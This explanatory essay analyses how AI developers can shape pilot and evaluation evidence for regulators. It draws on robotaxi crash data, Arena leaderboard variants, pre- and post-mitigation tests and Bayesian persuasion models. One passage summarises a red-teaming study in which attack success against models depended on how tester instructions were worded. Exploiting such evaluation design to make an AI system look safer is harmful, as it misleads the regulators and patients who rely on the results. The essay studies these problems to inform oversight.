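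The later trials cut electricity use by 1.26% on average. Allcott's two methods overpredicted this by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, or roughly one third and one half of the true effect. In a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. The ten trials themselves were sound. They covered about 508,000 households across the country, and each compared randomly chosen groups.

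The early sites were unusual because suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas adopted the programme sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Many suppliers also started with the households that used the most electricity and had the most to save. Allcott adjusted his predictions for differences between early and later households, such as the share with electric heating, but the predictions for individual sites still did not correlate positively with the actual results. A regulator therefore can't rely on statistical adjustments to correct for badly chosen pilot sites.

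Allcott also describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation that clears a neck artery. The trials admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. They found the operation fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled. Later research found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients. An AI triage pilot in well-staffed teaching hospitals could mislead a regulator in the same way.

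Convenient sites can understate a programme's effect. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (Olsen, 2022) cites research on an American reading programme that looked less effective in hand-picked school districts than in all the districts that received funding. Researchers often recruit large, urban and disadvantaged districts because those can supply many pupils, not because they expect the best results there. But a developer that wants approval and knows where its system performs well has a clear reason to choose favourable sites.

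Olsen's remedy is to cap the number of sites of each type. The researchers use a survey to estimate each type's share, set limits slightly above those shares, and stop recruiting a type once it reaches its limit. Recruiters can still find willing sites in their own way. A triage regulator could cap the share of teaching hospitals like this, but it would also need to require a minimum number of hard cases, because even a perfectly representative pilot of 250 patients would contain too few.

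### Robotaxis

Companies that run driverless taxis choose the cities, roads and weather in which their cars build up a safety record. Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles in more than ten American cities, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Some of the country's largest cities are still reluctant to let Waymo in, and the company hopes its safety record will help persuade them.

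By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

Comparisons like these depend on matching the human driving to the robotaxi driving. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026), Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano described filtering by vehicle type, road type and geography. The human benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates and leaves out freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

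Crash rates vary widely by location. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Measured against the San Francisco benchmark, ordinary Phoenix drivers would have 71% fewer injury crashes without any self-driving technology. Weighting the benchmark by district can also correct a bias against the company. Taxis do much of their driving in dense areas, where crash rates are generally higher, so a plain city average would probably make Waymo look worse than it is.

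The matching is incomplete. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages, but crash rates are generally higher late at night. The five areas also get very little snow. A good record in dry weather is evidence about driving in snow only to the extent that cars that do well in one tend to do well in the other, so a regulator in a snowy city should give that record less weight than a regulator in Phoenix should.

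Infobae reports that some critics also object to the human drivers used for comparison. They argue that comparing new, sensor-equipped cars with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the status quo. That comparison seems right for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, but not for one deciding between robotaxis and new human-driven cars with the same braking technology.

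In its own comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people typically report to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives the results by city: the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction overall, very close to Waymo's own figure. This agreement is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers where they operate, though the pooled figure hides a lot of variation.

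The amount of driving in each city also matters. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, which its page shows as a 100% reduction in both cities. At the human benchmark rate, there would have been about ten such crashes over Waymo's 67 million miles in Los Angeles and about two over its 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance of having no such crashes in Los Angeles, but about a 15% chance in Atlanta.

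### The data that regulators require

Since 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The order covers any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. Infobae counts 797 crashes involving Waymo vehicles in six months of these reports. Human drivers often don't report such minor crashes, so when IIHS reviewed 736 crashes, it kept only the 22% that it judged a human driver would have reported.

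Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage data. According to ConsumerAffairs, Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and other companies don't have to disclose comparable figures. Carrier Management (2026) reports that IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Without mileage, a regulator can't tell whether a company has few crashes because its cars are safe or because they rarely drive. To compare companies fairly, the regulator would also need to know how those miles divide between places, road types and weather.

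A supervised car's crash record also depends partly on the safety driver, a person in the car who can take over. Of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes, 64 happened in driverless operation. CBT News notes that IIHS removed crashes with a safety driver in the car, which was the right choice for a study of driverless cars.

The same applies to a triage pilot in which a nurse checks the output. Suppose the nurse catches nine in ten serious errors and the developer counts only those that reach patients. A clean record on 150 hard cases would then raise the regulator's posterior from 0.3 to 0.36, compared with 0.87 if the service had worked alone. The regulator can avoid losing this evidence by requiring the developer to log the service's recommendations before the nurse corrects them.

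### Good reasons to start with easy cases

The pilot that gives the regulator the most information may also expose patients to the most danger. If the triage service is unsafe and runs unchecked, a pilot with 25 hard cases among 250 will produce about one serious error on average, while one with 150 hard cases will produce about three. A responsible developer might choose the easier pilot for that reason alone. Allcott makes a similar point about energy suppliers. When a programme's effectiveness is uncertain, starting with the most responsive households gets the most from a limited budget, even though early results then predict later ones poorly.

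Easy cases can also reveal crude faults. The example assumes that an unsafe service performs as well as a safe one on easy patients, but a new system might have a software bug that affects every patient. If it made serious errors in 5% of all cases, it would have practically no chance of getting through 250 easy ones without an error. It makes sense to find such a fault before the service handles hard cases.

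The developer can then test hard cases without relying on the service to treat anyone. It could run the service without showing nurses its recommendations while they make the decisions, or let nurses check every recommendation and log the original. Either way the regulator can get its 107 hard cases, but the pilot will take more staff time and the launch will be slower.

The regulator can also limit approval to the kind of patients in the pilot, much as Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals restricts which prescriptions are eligible. In the triage example, a safe and an unsafe service perform equally well with easy patients, so unchecked use for those patients alone would be reasonable if a 0.2% error rate is acceptable. But somebody would have to identify the hard cases reliably before they reached the service. If the developer later asked to extend unchecked use to hard cases, the regulator's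 estimate would still be 0.3, even after a clean record with 10,000 easy patients.

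## Choosing the metric, the difficulty and the stopping point

Even when the regulator has chosen the pilot's patients, the developer of the triage service may still decide what to measure, how hard to try to make the service fail, and when to end the pilot. Each choice can change the regulator's decision even if every number in the final report is true.

### What the pilot measures

Suppose the developer reports overall accuracy, the share of patients that the service sorts correctly. A safe service gets 90% right, and an unsafe one does just as well except for its extra serious errors. If one patient in ten is a hard case, the unsafe service from the earlier example makes a serious error with 0.38% of patients and the safe one with 0.2%, so their overall accuracy differs by 0.18 percentage points. In a pilot of 10,000 patients, chance typically moves measured accuracy by about 0.3 points,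 so the regulator would learn very little. When the pilot counted serious errors instead, making none in 107 hard cases was enough for approval. A developer could also raise its overall accuracy by getting better at sorting sprains and coughs while getting worse at sorting heart attacks.

A developer may also measure a proxy, something that usually accompanies harm but isn't the harm itself. Complaints are a proxy for errors, but patients rarely complain about errors they never discover. Agreement with nurses is another proxy, but the service scores worse when it correctly disagrees with a nurse and better when both make the same mistake.

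Small changes in a metric's definition can change the results substantially. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, used to score how quickly a model recovered after a failed command, so a model that never failed got no credit. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the company switched to counting failures per command in October 2026, and that this shifted many models' scores. A triage developer could similarly choose between reporting how fast staff corrected errors and how many errors there were.

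Proxies can also get worse once developers train their systems to do well on them. One possible remedy is to keep the test questions secret. In a simulated market with six AI developers, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, found that secret benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction in most cases but widened it in a few. They treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as a forecast.

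The developer can hide information by reporting only a pass or a fail. Suppose 60% of safe services and 2% of unsafe ones get a high score, while 30% of safe services and 8% of unsafe ones get a middling score. If both scores count as a pass, 90% of safe services and 10% of unsafe ones pass. The posterior probability that a service is safe is 0.79 after a pass, so the regulator approves and gains 0.06 on average. If the regulator could see the scores, it would approve the high scorers (posterior 0.93) and refuse the middling ones (0.62), and its average gain would rise to 0.14.

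Rankings also leave out how far apart the models scored. Researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two votes out of 57,477 changed which model came first on Arena, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

### Testing a different version

The tested system may also differ from the one the public will use. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests of an AI model without its safeguards, which estimate how much harm the model could do if somebody got round them, from tests with the safeguards in place, which estimate how well they work.

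Bowen and colleagues ran a small case study on four models that are now old. They used about 400 multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge of dangerous chemistry, and 39 open-ended requests to see how often each model would help.

| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
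| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 looks as risky as GPT-4o on the knowledge test alone, but on the compliance test alone it looks as safe as the two models that scored much lower on the knowledge test. A developer that could choose which test to report could make o1 look better or worse, even if it ran both tests properly.

At the time, Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, Anthropic had published results only for a version of Claude that seldom refused, and OpenAI had published both kinds for o1. Bowen and colleagues don't show that any company chose which version to report in order to look good. A company can also have a decent reason to run only one kind of test, since a model that lacks dangerous knowledge is fairly safe even if it never refuses. But a regulator that will later rule on a more capable model would want to know whether the safeguards work.

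Meta provided a clearer case of a mismatch in 2025. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model that competed on Arena was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly released version. A triage developer could similarly pilot its service with an expensive safety filter and then leave the filter out of the commercial version.

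### The best of five metrics

In the earlier example, 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones pass the metric. If the developer and the regulator fix this metric in advance, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the regulator's probability that the system is safe from 0.3 to 0.79, which is enough for approval.

Now suppose the developer tries five such metrics and reports one that the service passed. If the five results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

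safe system: 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999

unsafe system: 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

The likelihood ratio falls to about 2.4 and the posterior to 0.51, which is below the approval threshold of 0.75. The regulator should now refuse approval, even though the developer's report could be identical to the earlier one. Even a choice between two metrics would lower the posterior to 0.69, which is also below the threshold.

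A regulator that didn't know about the other four metrics would approve 59% of services, almost half of them unsafe, and its average payoff would be −0.56. If the developer had to report all five results, the regulator could approve only services that passed at least three of the tests. About 99% of safe services and 0.9% of unsafe ones would do so. The regulator's average payoff would then be 0.28, close to the 0.3 from a perfect test.

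Picking the metric with the best result does more harm the more independent the five metrics are. If all five always gave the same result, the choice would do no harm.

As with secretly chosen trial sites, the developer can lose from this freedom. A regulator that knows the developer fixed its metric in advance will approve 34% of the time, but one that suspects the developer of choosing it later will refuse every time.

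### Private variants on Arena

Developers have had this kind of choice on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor types in a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these contests and found that some companies tested several versions of a model in private and published only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private variants from Meta, in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

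To see how much luck could raise a score, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is only noise. That is right, but a company that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from noise. With margins this wide, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average.

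LMArena puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also objects, fairly, that Singh and colleagues chose the spread between variants in their simulation, so the size of the simulated gain has little to do with Arena itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the gain as roughly 100 points for ten variants in one passage and 50 points for twenty in another, but the basic effect doesn't depend on either figure.

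Some of the gain may be real, because variants differ in quality, and LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But a regulator can treat a higher-scoring model as safer only if the metric tracks safety. Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of Arena data. Raising its share of the training mix from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to its own leaderboard.

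Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, as they disclose. Arena has sold evaluation services to AI developers since September 2025, and investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model tested privately gets only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after release. A company that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can halt the test or withhold the score.

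The fresh votes should remove most of the luck from the winning variant's score. But companies may still test several variants privately, and Arena sends them the results without publishing the scores. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to set a public limit, such as three variants at a time. The fresh votes may be enough for consumers choosing a chatbot, but a regulator would also want to see the discarded results, because 26 failures by closely related variants of a system are evidence about that system.

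### How hard the test is

Suppose each service gets a safety score in the pilot. Scores are normally distributed among both safe and unsafe services, and safe services score two standard deviations higher on average. The developer can't change the test but may set the pass mark. It will choose a mark that 78% of safe services and 11% of unsafe ones reach. After a pass, the posterior probability that the service is safe is then exactly 0.75. The developer wins approval 31% of the time, and the regulator gains nothing.

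The regulator would prefer a much higher pass mark, which only 51% of safe services and 2.4% of unsafe ones reach. With that mark, it would approve 17% of services and gain 0.10. The two sides disagree because the developer only needs the average passing service to justify approval, while the regulator wants even the service that barely passes to justify it. At the developer's mark, a service that barely passes has a posterior probability of about 0.4 of being safe, but the strongest services raise the average enough to justify approval.

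With AI systems, the difficulty also depends on how hard the testers try. Many developers use red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems try to make a model behave harmfully. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied the written instructions that testers receive. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and found that the instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some contained worked examples or detailed definitions of harm, and others had neither.

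They then ran an experiment that varied only the instructions. They took five real templates, from Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, and adapted each to three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail. That made 45 sets of instructions. One AI model wrote 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers tried every attack on five target models, making 22,500 attempts. Another AI model judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Some responses failed for technical reasons, which left 20,812 for the analysis.

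| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Name a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Name a narrower kind | 16.1% |
| Name one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With worked examples | 21.7% |
| Without worked examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |

If passing had required that fewer than one in six attacks succeed, the targets as a group would have passed when the instructions had no examples and failed when the instructions included them.

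The effect of more detailed instructions varied between models. On one of the better-guarded models, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only about 5% did when they named a narrower kind. A pilot plan with the narrower wording might look more rigorous to a regulator, yet it would have made this model seem more than twice as safe.

Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model did (1.31). The main patterns also held when they used a leading commercial model as the attacker or the target.

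The evidence is better for the kind of harm and the level of detail, which the researchers deliberately varied, than for length, examples and definitions, which came with the templates. Comparing instructions with and without examples therefore means comparing a few templates that also differ in other ways. The main experiment also used only one attacker and one judge.

The experiment shows that red-teaming results are sensitive to the design. It does not show that developers exploit this, since nobody in the study picked instructions to make a model look safe. But a developer could exploit it with very little effort, by trying a few wordings in private and proposing the one with which red-teaming found the least harm.

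### Stopping at a good moment

Even if the regulator fixes the patients, the metric and the difficulty, and sees every result as it comes in, the developer can get the whole advantage of designing the test just by choosing when to stop it.

Let m be the regulator's starting probability that the service is safe. Each result moves that probability up or down. The developer stops as soon as it reaches p, where the regulator will approve, and gives up if it falls to a. Call the chance of reaching p first q. At the end, the probability is p with chance q and a with chance 1 − q. As before, the average must equal the starting probability:

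q × p + (1 − q) × a = m

which gives

q = (m − a) / (p − a)

The formula is exact if the probability moves in steps too small to jump past p or a, and if it is sure to reach one of them eventually. For the triage service, m is 0.3 and p is 0.75. A developer that gives up at 0.2 wins approval 18% of the time, and one that gives up at 0.1 wins it 31% of the time. If the developer never gives up, a is 0 and q is 0.3/0.75 = 0.4. The best test the developer could have designed also gave it a 40% chance of approval, and in both cases the regulator gains nothing.

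In the pilot with hard cases, the developer won approval 32% of the time when it committed to 107 cases and needed a clean record. If it may continue after a serious error, it needs about 127 more clean cases to make up for the error, because an error is ten times as probable from an unsafe service. A service with one error can therefore still get approval after about 234 clean cases. Continuing for as long as it takes raises the developer's chance of approval to 40%.

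The idea goes back to the early model that Kamenica mentions, from *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005). In the model, one person decides how much evidence to collect, and everything she finds becomes public at once. She can't hide any of it, but she still gains from being able to stop collecting. Brocas and Carrillo published a version in 2007 as *Influence Through Ignorance*.

The press release *Too much information?* (2008) gives the example of a drug company that has to publish every study. If early trials find no short-term side effects, the company may decide not to run follow-up trials. According to USC, where both economists worked, competition between sources of information weakens this effect in the model and sometimes removes it. If hospitals could run their own pilots of the triage service, the developer could no longer keep the regulator's belief at 0.75 by stopping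 its own pilot.

### Why open data doesn't solve the problem

A developer can share all its pilot data live and still influence the regulator by choosing when to stop the pilot. In *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2025) model a sender who can blur or delay what the receiver sees as evidence arrives continuously, and who can also choose when to stop. Time is costly in the model, and each extra month costs at least as much as the one before. Under these assumptions, they prove that the sender can do no better than to show everything and persuade only through the choice of when to stop.

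The proof starts with the posterior beliefs that the sender wants the receiver to reach. Blurring the evidence cannot produce these beliefs faster, on average, than showing all of it. Blurring also makes the length of the process less predictable, which hurts the sender if long delays are disproportionately harmful. So for any blurred process, there is one that shows all the evidence, leads to the same beliefs and leaves the sender no worse off.

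Two conditions matter. First, the sender must know nothing about the system beyond the evidence so far, though many real developers know more. Second, the receiver must never learn faster than she would have from the open data, which rules out a sender that holds evidence back and then releases it in a burst.

The cost of time also explains why a developer would give up before its chances reach zero. By a formula in the paper, a triage developer that gives up at 0.01 instead of 0.1 raises its chance of approval from 31% to 39%, but its pilot takes two and a half times as long on average. Raising the chance to 40% would require a pilot with no limit on its average length. Urgun and Whitmeyer find that the chance of persuasion falls as delay becomes more costly and rises as evidence becomes clearer.

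### Fixing the length in advance

Pre-registration can prevent the developer from stopping a pilot when the results look good, because the developer publishes its plan, including the number of patients, before the pilot starts. *Persuasion Through Trial Design* (Arcuri, 2021) compares pre-registration with sequential trials, in which a researcher looks at each result before deciding whether to enrol another patient. In both cases, the researcher controls only the number of patients, and every result is public.

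In Arcuri's model, each patient's result has a fixed probability of correctly indicating whether the treatment works. Each success cancels out a failure, so the policymaker considers only the difference between the two totals. In a sequential trial, the researcher stops as soon as successes outnumber failures by a large enough margin. With pre-registration, she has to choose the number of patients in advance and accept the final result.

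The table applies the model to the triage service, assuming that patients cost the developer nothing. It compares patients whose results are barely informative with those whose results are very informative.

| Chance that one result points the right way | Approval if the developer stops at will | Regulator's gain | Approval if the length is fixed | Regulator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 39% | 0.02 | 30% | 0.30 |
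| 90% | 38% | 0.07 | 34% | 0.06 |

In the first row, pre-registration helps the regulator a great deal. A developer that can stop at will only needs successes to lead failures by ten at some point, and one unsafe service in seven or eight reaches that lead by luck. If the length is fixed, the developer can't stop during a lucky streak. It then does best with a very large pilot, because a small one would fail too many safe services. With 1,000 patients, almost all the safe services pass and almost none of the unsafe ones do, so the regulator gains nearly as much as it would from a perfect test.

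In the second row, one success is enough to raise the posterior to 0.79, so the developer would pre-register a pilot with a single patient. If it could stop at will, it would keep going after a failure. The regulator would then see more evidence and approve some safe services that had a bad first result, so it does slightly better without pre-registration. Requiring the developer to fix the number of patients in advance doesn't guarantee that the number will be large.

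Most safety pilots are closer to the first row, because serious errors are rare and each patient adds little information. A regulator assessing a triage system should usually want the pilot's length set in writing before it starts.

Pre-registration shouldn't force a developer to continue a pilot that is hurting people. A plan can let the developer stop early for bad results but not for good ones. For example, if any serious error among the 107 hard cases will lead to refusal, stopping at the first error protects the remaining patients and doesn't change the decision.

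Arcuri assumes that the regulator sees every patient's result. Schnakenberg, Montgomery and Little, in *Pre-registration and private experimentation*, model a sender who can run one noisy experiment after another in private, which is closer to the position of a company with its own test servers. Henry and Ottaviani compare trials by who decides when to stop. Adusumilli and Vemulapati (2026), in *Designing Persuasive Experiments*, propose that the regulator set a minimum expected benefit and leave the design to the experimenter.

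### Pilots with several phases

A regulator often controls one part of the testing and leaves the rest to the developer. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials* models this situation. In drug trials, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration decides some of the experiments and the company designs others.

Suppose the developer designs the first phase of the triage pilot, and every service must then take the regulator's own test, which 90% of safe services and 10% of unsafe ones pass. The developer's best first phase raises its chance of approval only from 34% to 35%. The regulator gains 0.06, the same as from its own test alone, and can never gain less because it could ignore the first phase.

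An exemption can eliminate the regulator's gain from running its own test. Suppose that services with a top result in the first phase may skip that test. The developer will reuse the pilot that wins approval 40% of the time as its first phase, and the regulator will approve every service that gets the top result. Only services that are certainly unsafe go on to the second test, so the regulator learns nothing new from it and its gain falls back to zero. The paper proves a more general result for a system that is either safe or unsafe. If either result of the first phase leads to no real second test, both sides do exactly as well as if the developer had designed the whole trial.

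The order of the phases matters too. If the regulator's test comes first and the developer designs the follow-up, the developer faces an ordinary persuasion problem with a new starting belief. A service that fails the regulator's test has a posterior of 0.045. With a well-chosen follow-up, the developer can still win approval for 6% of these services, which raises its overall chance of approval from 34% to 38%. The regulator's gain stays at 0.06, so it gains nothing by letting the developer answer a failed test with evidence of its own choosing.

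## How much weight to give developer-designed evidence

When the pilot ends, the regulator has a report from a company that wants a particular answer. It would be natural to mark the result down for that reason alone. But how much to mark it down depends on how much of the design the regulator can see, and the regulator can work it out in four steps:

1. Reconstruct the pilot's design, from the choice of cases to the reporting rule.
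2. Calculate the likelihood ratio of the reported result under that design.
3. Adjust for differences between the patients in the pilot and the patients the system will meet after approval.
4. Allow for choices the developer may have made out of sight.

Reconstructing the design is easier if the developer has to write down what its tests assume. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require this of companies that test AI models for dangerous abilities. A company would have to explain why it thinks its testers considered every way the model could cause harm, that a model which fails the test task would also fail the dangerous one, and that the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. Outside experts would review these explanations, and high-risk development would stop if the explanations were inadequate.

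Barnett and Thiergart hold that, without such a justification, nobody should infer anything beyond the specific tests. A regulator that uses Bayes' rule can be less strict by giving each assumption some probability of being wrong, which lowers the likelihood ratio without discarding the result. This seems reasonable for triage, where hospitals have long records of how errors happen. It is much harder to do for harms an AI system might cause by acting on its own, because the system might find methods that no tester thought of, and nobody has a good basis for estimating the probability.

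The calculation itself is short. Take the fixed metric from the best-of-five example, which 90% of safe services and 10% of unsafe ones pass. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 9 and gives a posterior of 0.79. Now suppose the pilot included only adults, but the service will also see children. One unsafe service in 20 has a fault that affects only children, so it passes as often as a safe service does. The share of unsafe services that pass is then

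0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14%

The likelihood ratio falls to 6.4 and the posterior to 0.73, just below the approval threshold of 0.75. The regulator should refuse general approval, though it could approve the service for adults, for whom the posterior is 0.82. Statistical reweighting can't correct for this kind of omission, because a pilot without children produces no data on children.

### Why a visible design needs no extra discount

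None of these calculations has included a penalty for the developer's motive. To see why, write Bayes' rule with a separate term for the choice of design:

posterior odds = prior odds × design ratio × result ratio

The design ratio is how often developers of safe services choose this design divided by how often developers of unsafe services do. The result ratio is the likelihood ratio used so far. If the developer knows no more than the regulator about whether its service is safe, the design ratio is 1, even if the developer is greedy. Greed can affect which design the developer picks, but a safe service passes a given test as often as it would if someone else had picked the design.

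Suppose a university with no stake in the outcome and a developer with a large stake each run the pilot with 107 hard cases, and neither finds a serious error. The regulator's posterior should be 0.75 after either pilot. The developer's motive explains why it stopped at 107 hard cases when 150 would have been more convincing, but the calculation already accounts for the number of hard cases.

A flat penalty for bias counts the same fact twice. Suppose the regulator halves the likelihood ratio of every pilot that a developer designed. A pass on the fixed metric then counts as 4.5 and not 9, the posterior comes out at 0.66, and the regulator refuses a service that it should have approved. It loses the average gain of 0.06 that the pilot would have given it. The penalty also falls equally on developers who chose demanding tests and developers who chose easy ones. (Announcing a bar above 0.75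 in advance is a different matter, because it can change which pilot the developer runs.)

Industry-funded studies may well favour the industry, but a developer that openly picks an easier test will also pass more often, and the likelihood ratio already allows for this. It is better to compare developers with independent testers who follow the same written design. If developers still pass more often, they are probably making choices that the design doesn't show, and those choices warrant a separate discount.

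The argument also requires the regulator to know the false pass rate. If the only estimate comes from the developer, an important part of the design is still hidden. Uncertainty about the rate need not change how much weight a single pass deserves. If the rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, an unsafe service passes 10% of the time on average, so a single pass deserves the same weight as if the rate were known to be 10%. But if the developer's estimate is likely to be too low, a regulator who relies on it will probably give a pass too much weight.

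### Choices the regulator can't see

Suppose the developer says that it fixed its metric in advance, but nobody registered the plan. The regulator thinks there is a probability q that the developer in fact tried five metrics and reported one that the service passed. If the developer was honest, the posterior after a pass is 0.79. If it picked the best of five, the posterior is 0.51. The correct posterior is a mixture of the two:

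posterior = (1 − w) × 0.79 + w × 0.51

Here w is the probability that the developer picked from five metrics, given that it reported a pass. w is higher than q because a developer that picks from five metrics gets a pass 59% of the time, while an honest one gets a pass only 34% of the time.

| Suspicion before the result (q) | Suspicion after a pass (w) | Posterior that the service is safe |
|---|---|---|
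| 0% | 0% | 0.79 |
| 5% | 8% | 0.77 |
| 10% | 16% | 0.749 |
| 25% | 37% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 63% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.51 |

A suspicion of about 10% is enough to bring the posterior below 0.75. A regulator that gave the bad case a weight of 10% without updating its suspicion would get 0.77 and wrongly approve the service.

One way to set q is to audit earlier pilots and count how many developers switched metrics. If the regulator starts out treating every frequency as equally likely and finds no switches in n audits, its estimate of the probability that the next developer switches is 1/(n + 2). Nine clean audits would bring this down to 9%, just low enough for approval. If one audit found a switch, the regulator would need 19 audits in total. This assumes that an audit reliably catches a switch and that the next developer resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful when much more money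 is at stake.

Comparing pass rates is a much weaker way to estimate q. If one developer in ten picks from five metrics, developers as a group will pass about 36.5% of the time, compared with 34% for independent testers using the same design. The regulator would need roughly 3,000 pilots of each kind to tell these rates apart with any confidence.

The regulator can also estimate q from the developer's incentives. Trying five metrics raises the chance of a pass by 25 percentage points. If this costs almost nothing and nobody can find out, a purely self-interested developer will do it every time, so q should be close to 1. If an audit would catch one switch in ten, the penalty would have to be about two and a half times the value of an approval to deter the developer. For any one calculating developer, q therefore tends to be close to 0 or 1, and a figure in between mostly reflects the regulator's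 uncertainty about what sort of company it is dealing with.

The regulator could also assume the worst about how many metrics the developer tried, but that number has no obvious upper limit. With five metrics the posterior is 0.51, but with fifty almost every unsafe service would pass at least one, and the posterior would stay at 0.30. Taken to its limit, the assumption makes every unverified result uninformative. It is reasonable when the developer could easily have proved what it did, for example by registering the plan, and chose not to.

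The regulator should probably start by calculating how likely it can be that the developer picked the best metric before the result no longer supports approval. For the fixed metric the limit is 9.7%, and without a registered plan or a decent record of audits, it is hard to be confident that the probability is that low for any developer. If only 1% of unsafe services passed each metric, the posterior would be 0.90 even if the regulator were certain that the developer had picked the best of five, so the regulator could approve the service without settling on a value for q. Flat penalties are therefore also flawed because they ignore the strength of the test, which determines how much the same hidden choice matters.

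The regulator's suspicion hurts the developer in the example, but that isn't true in general. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, model a sender who runs experiments in private and then decides which results to disclose. The receiver can verify the results she sees, but doesn't know how many experiments the sender was able to run. Arieli and Stewart prove that, under general conditions, the sender can still do as well as one who had committed to reporting everything.

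For example, suppose the regulator assumes that the developer will make five secret attempts. The developer then picks tests that every safe service passes and only 3% of unsafe ones pass. An unsafe service has about a 1 in 7 chance of passing at least one of the five, which equals the false pass rate of the developer's best visible pilot. The regulator correctly allows for the secret attempts and, after a pass, puts the probability that the service is safe at 0.75, but it gains nothing. Correct discounting keeps the regulator from losing on average, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the evidence's benefit. A related model, *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), adds an initial experiment before those that the receiver sees only if the sender discloses them. This resembles an agreed pilot accompanied by some private testing.

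### When the developer already knows something

Most developers test their systems before they propose a pilot, so the design ratio need not be 1. Suppose the regulator lets each developer choose between the fixed metric and a harder test that only safe services can pass. Developers of safe services choose the fixed metric 40% of the time, mostly to save money. Developers of unsafe services, many of whom have privately seen worrying results, choose it 80% of the time. Choosing the fixed metric then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which lowers the regulator's probability that the service is safe from 0.3 to 0.18 before the pilot begins. A pass on the fixed metric raises it only to 0.66.

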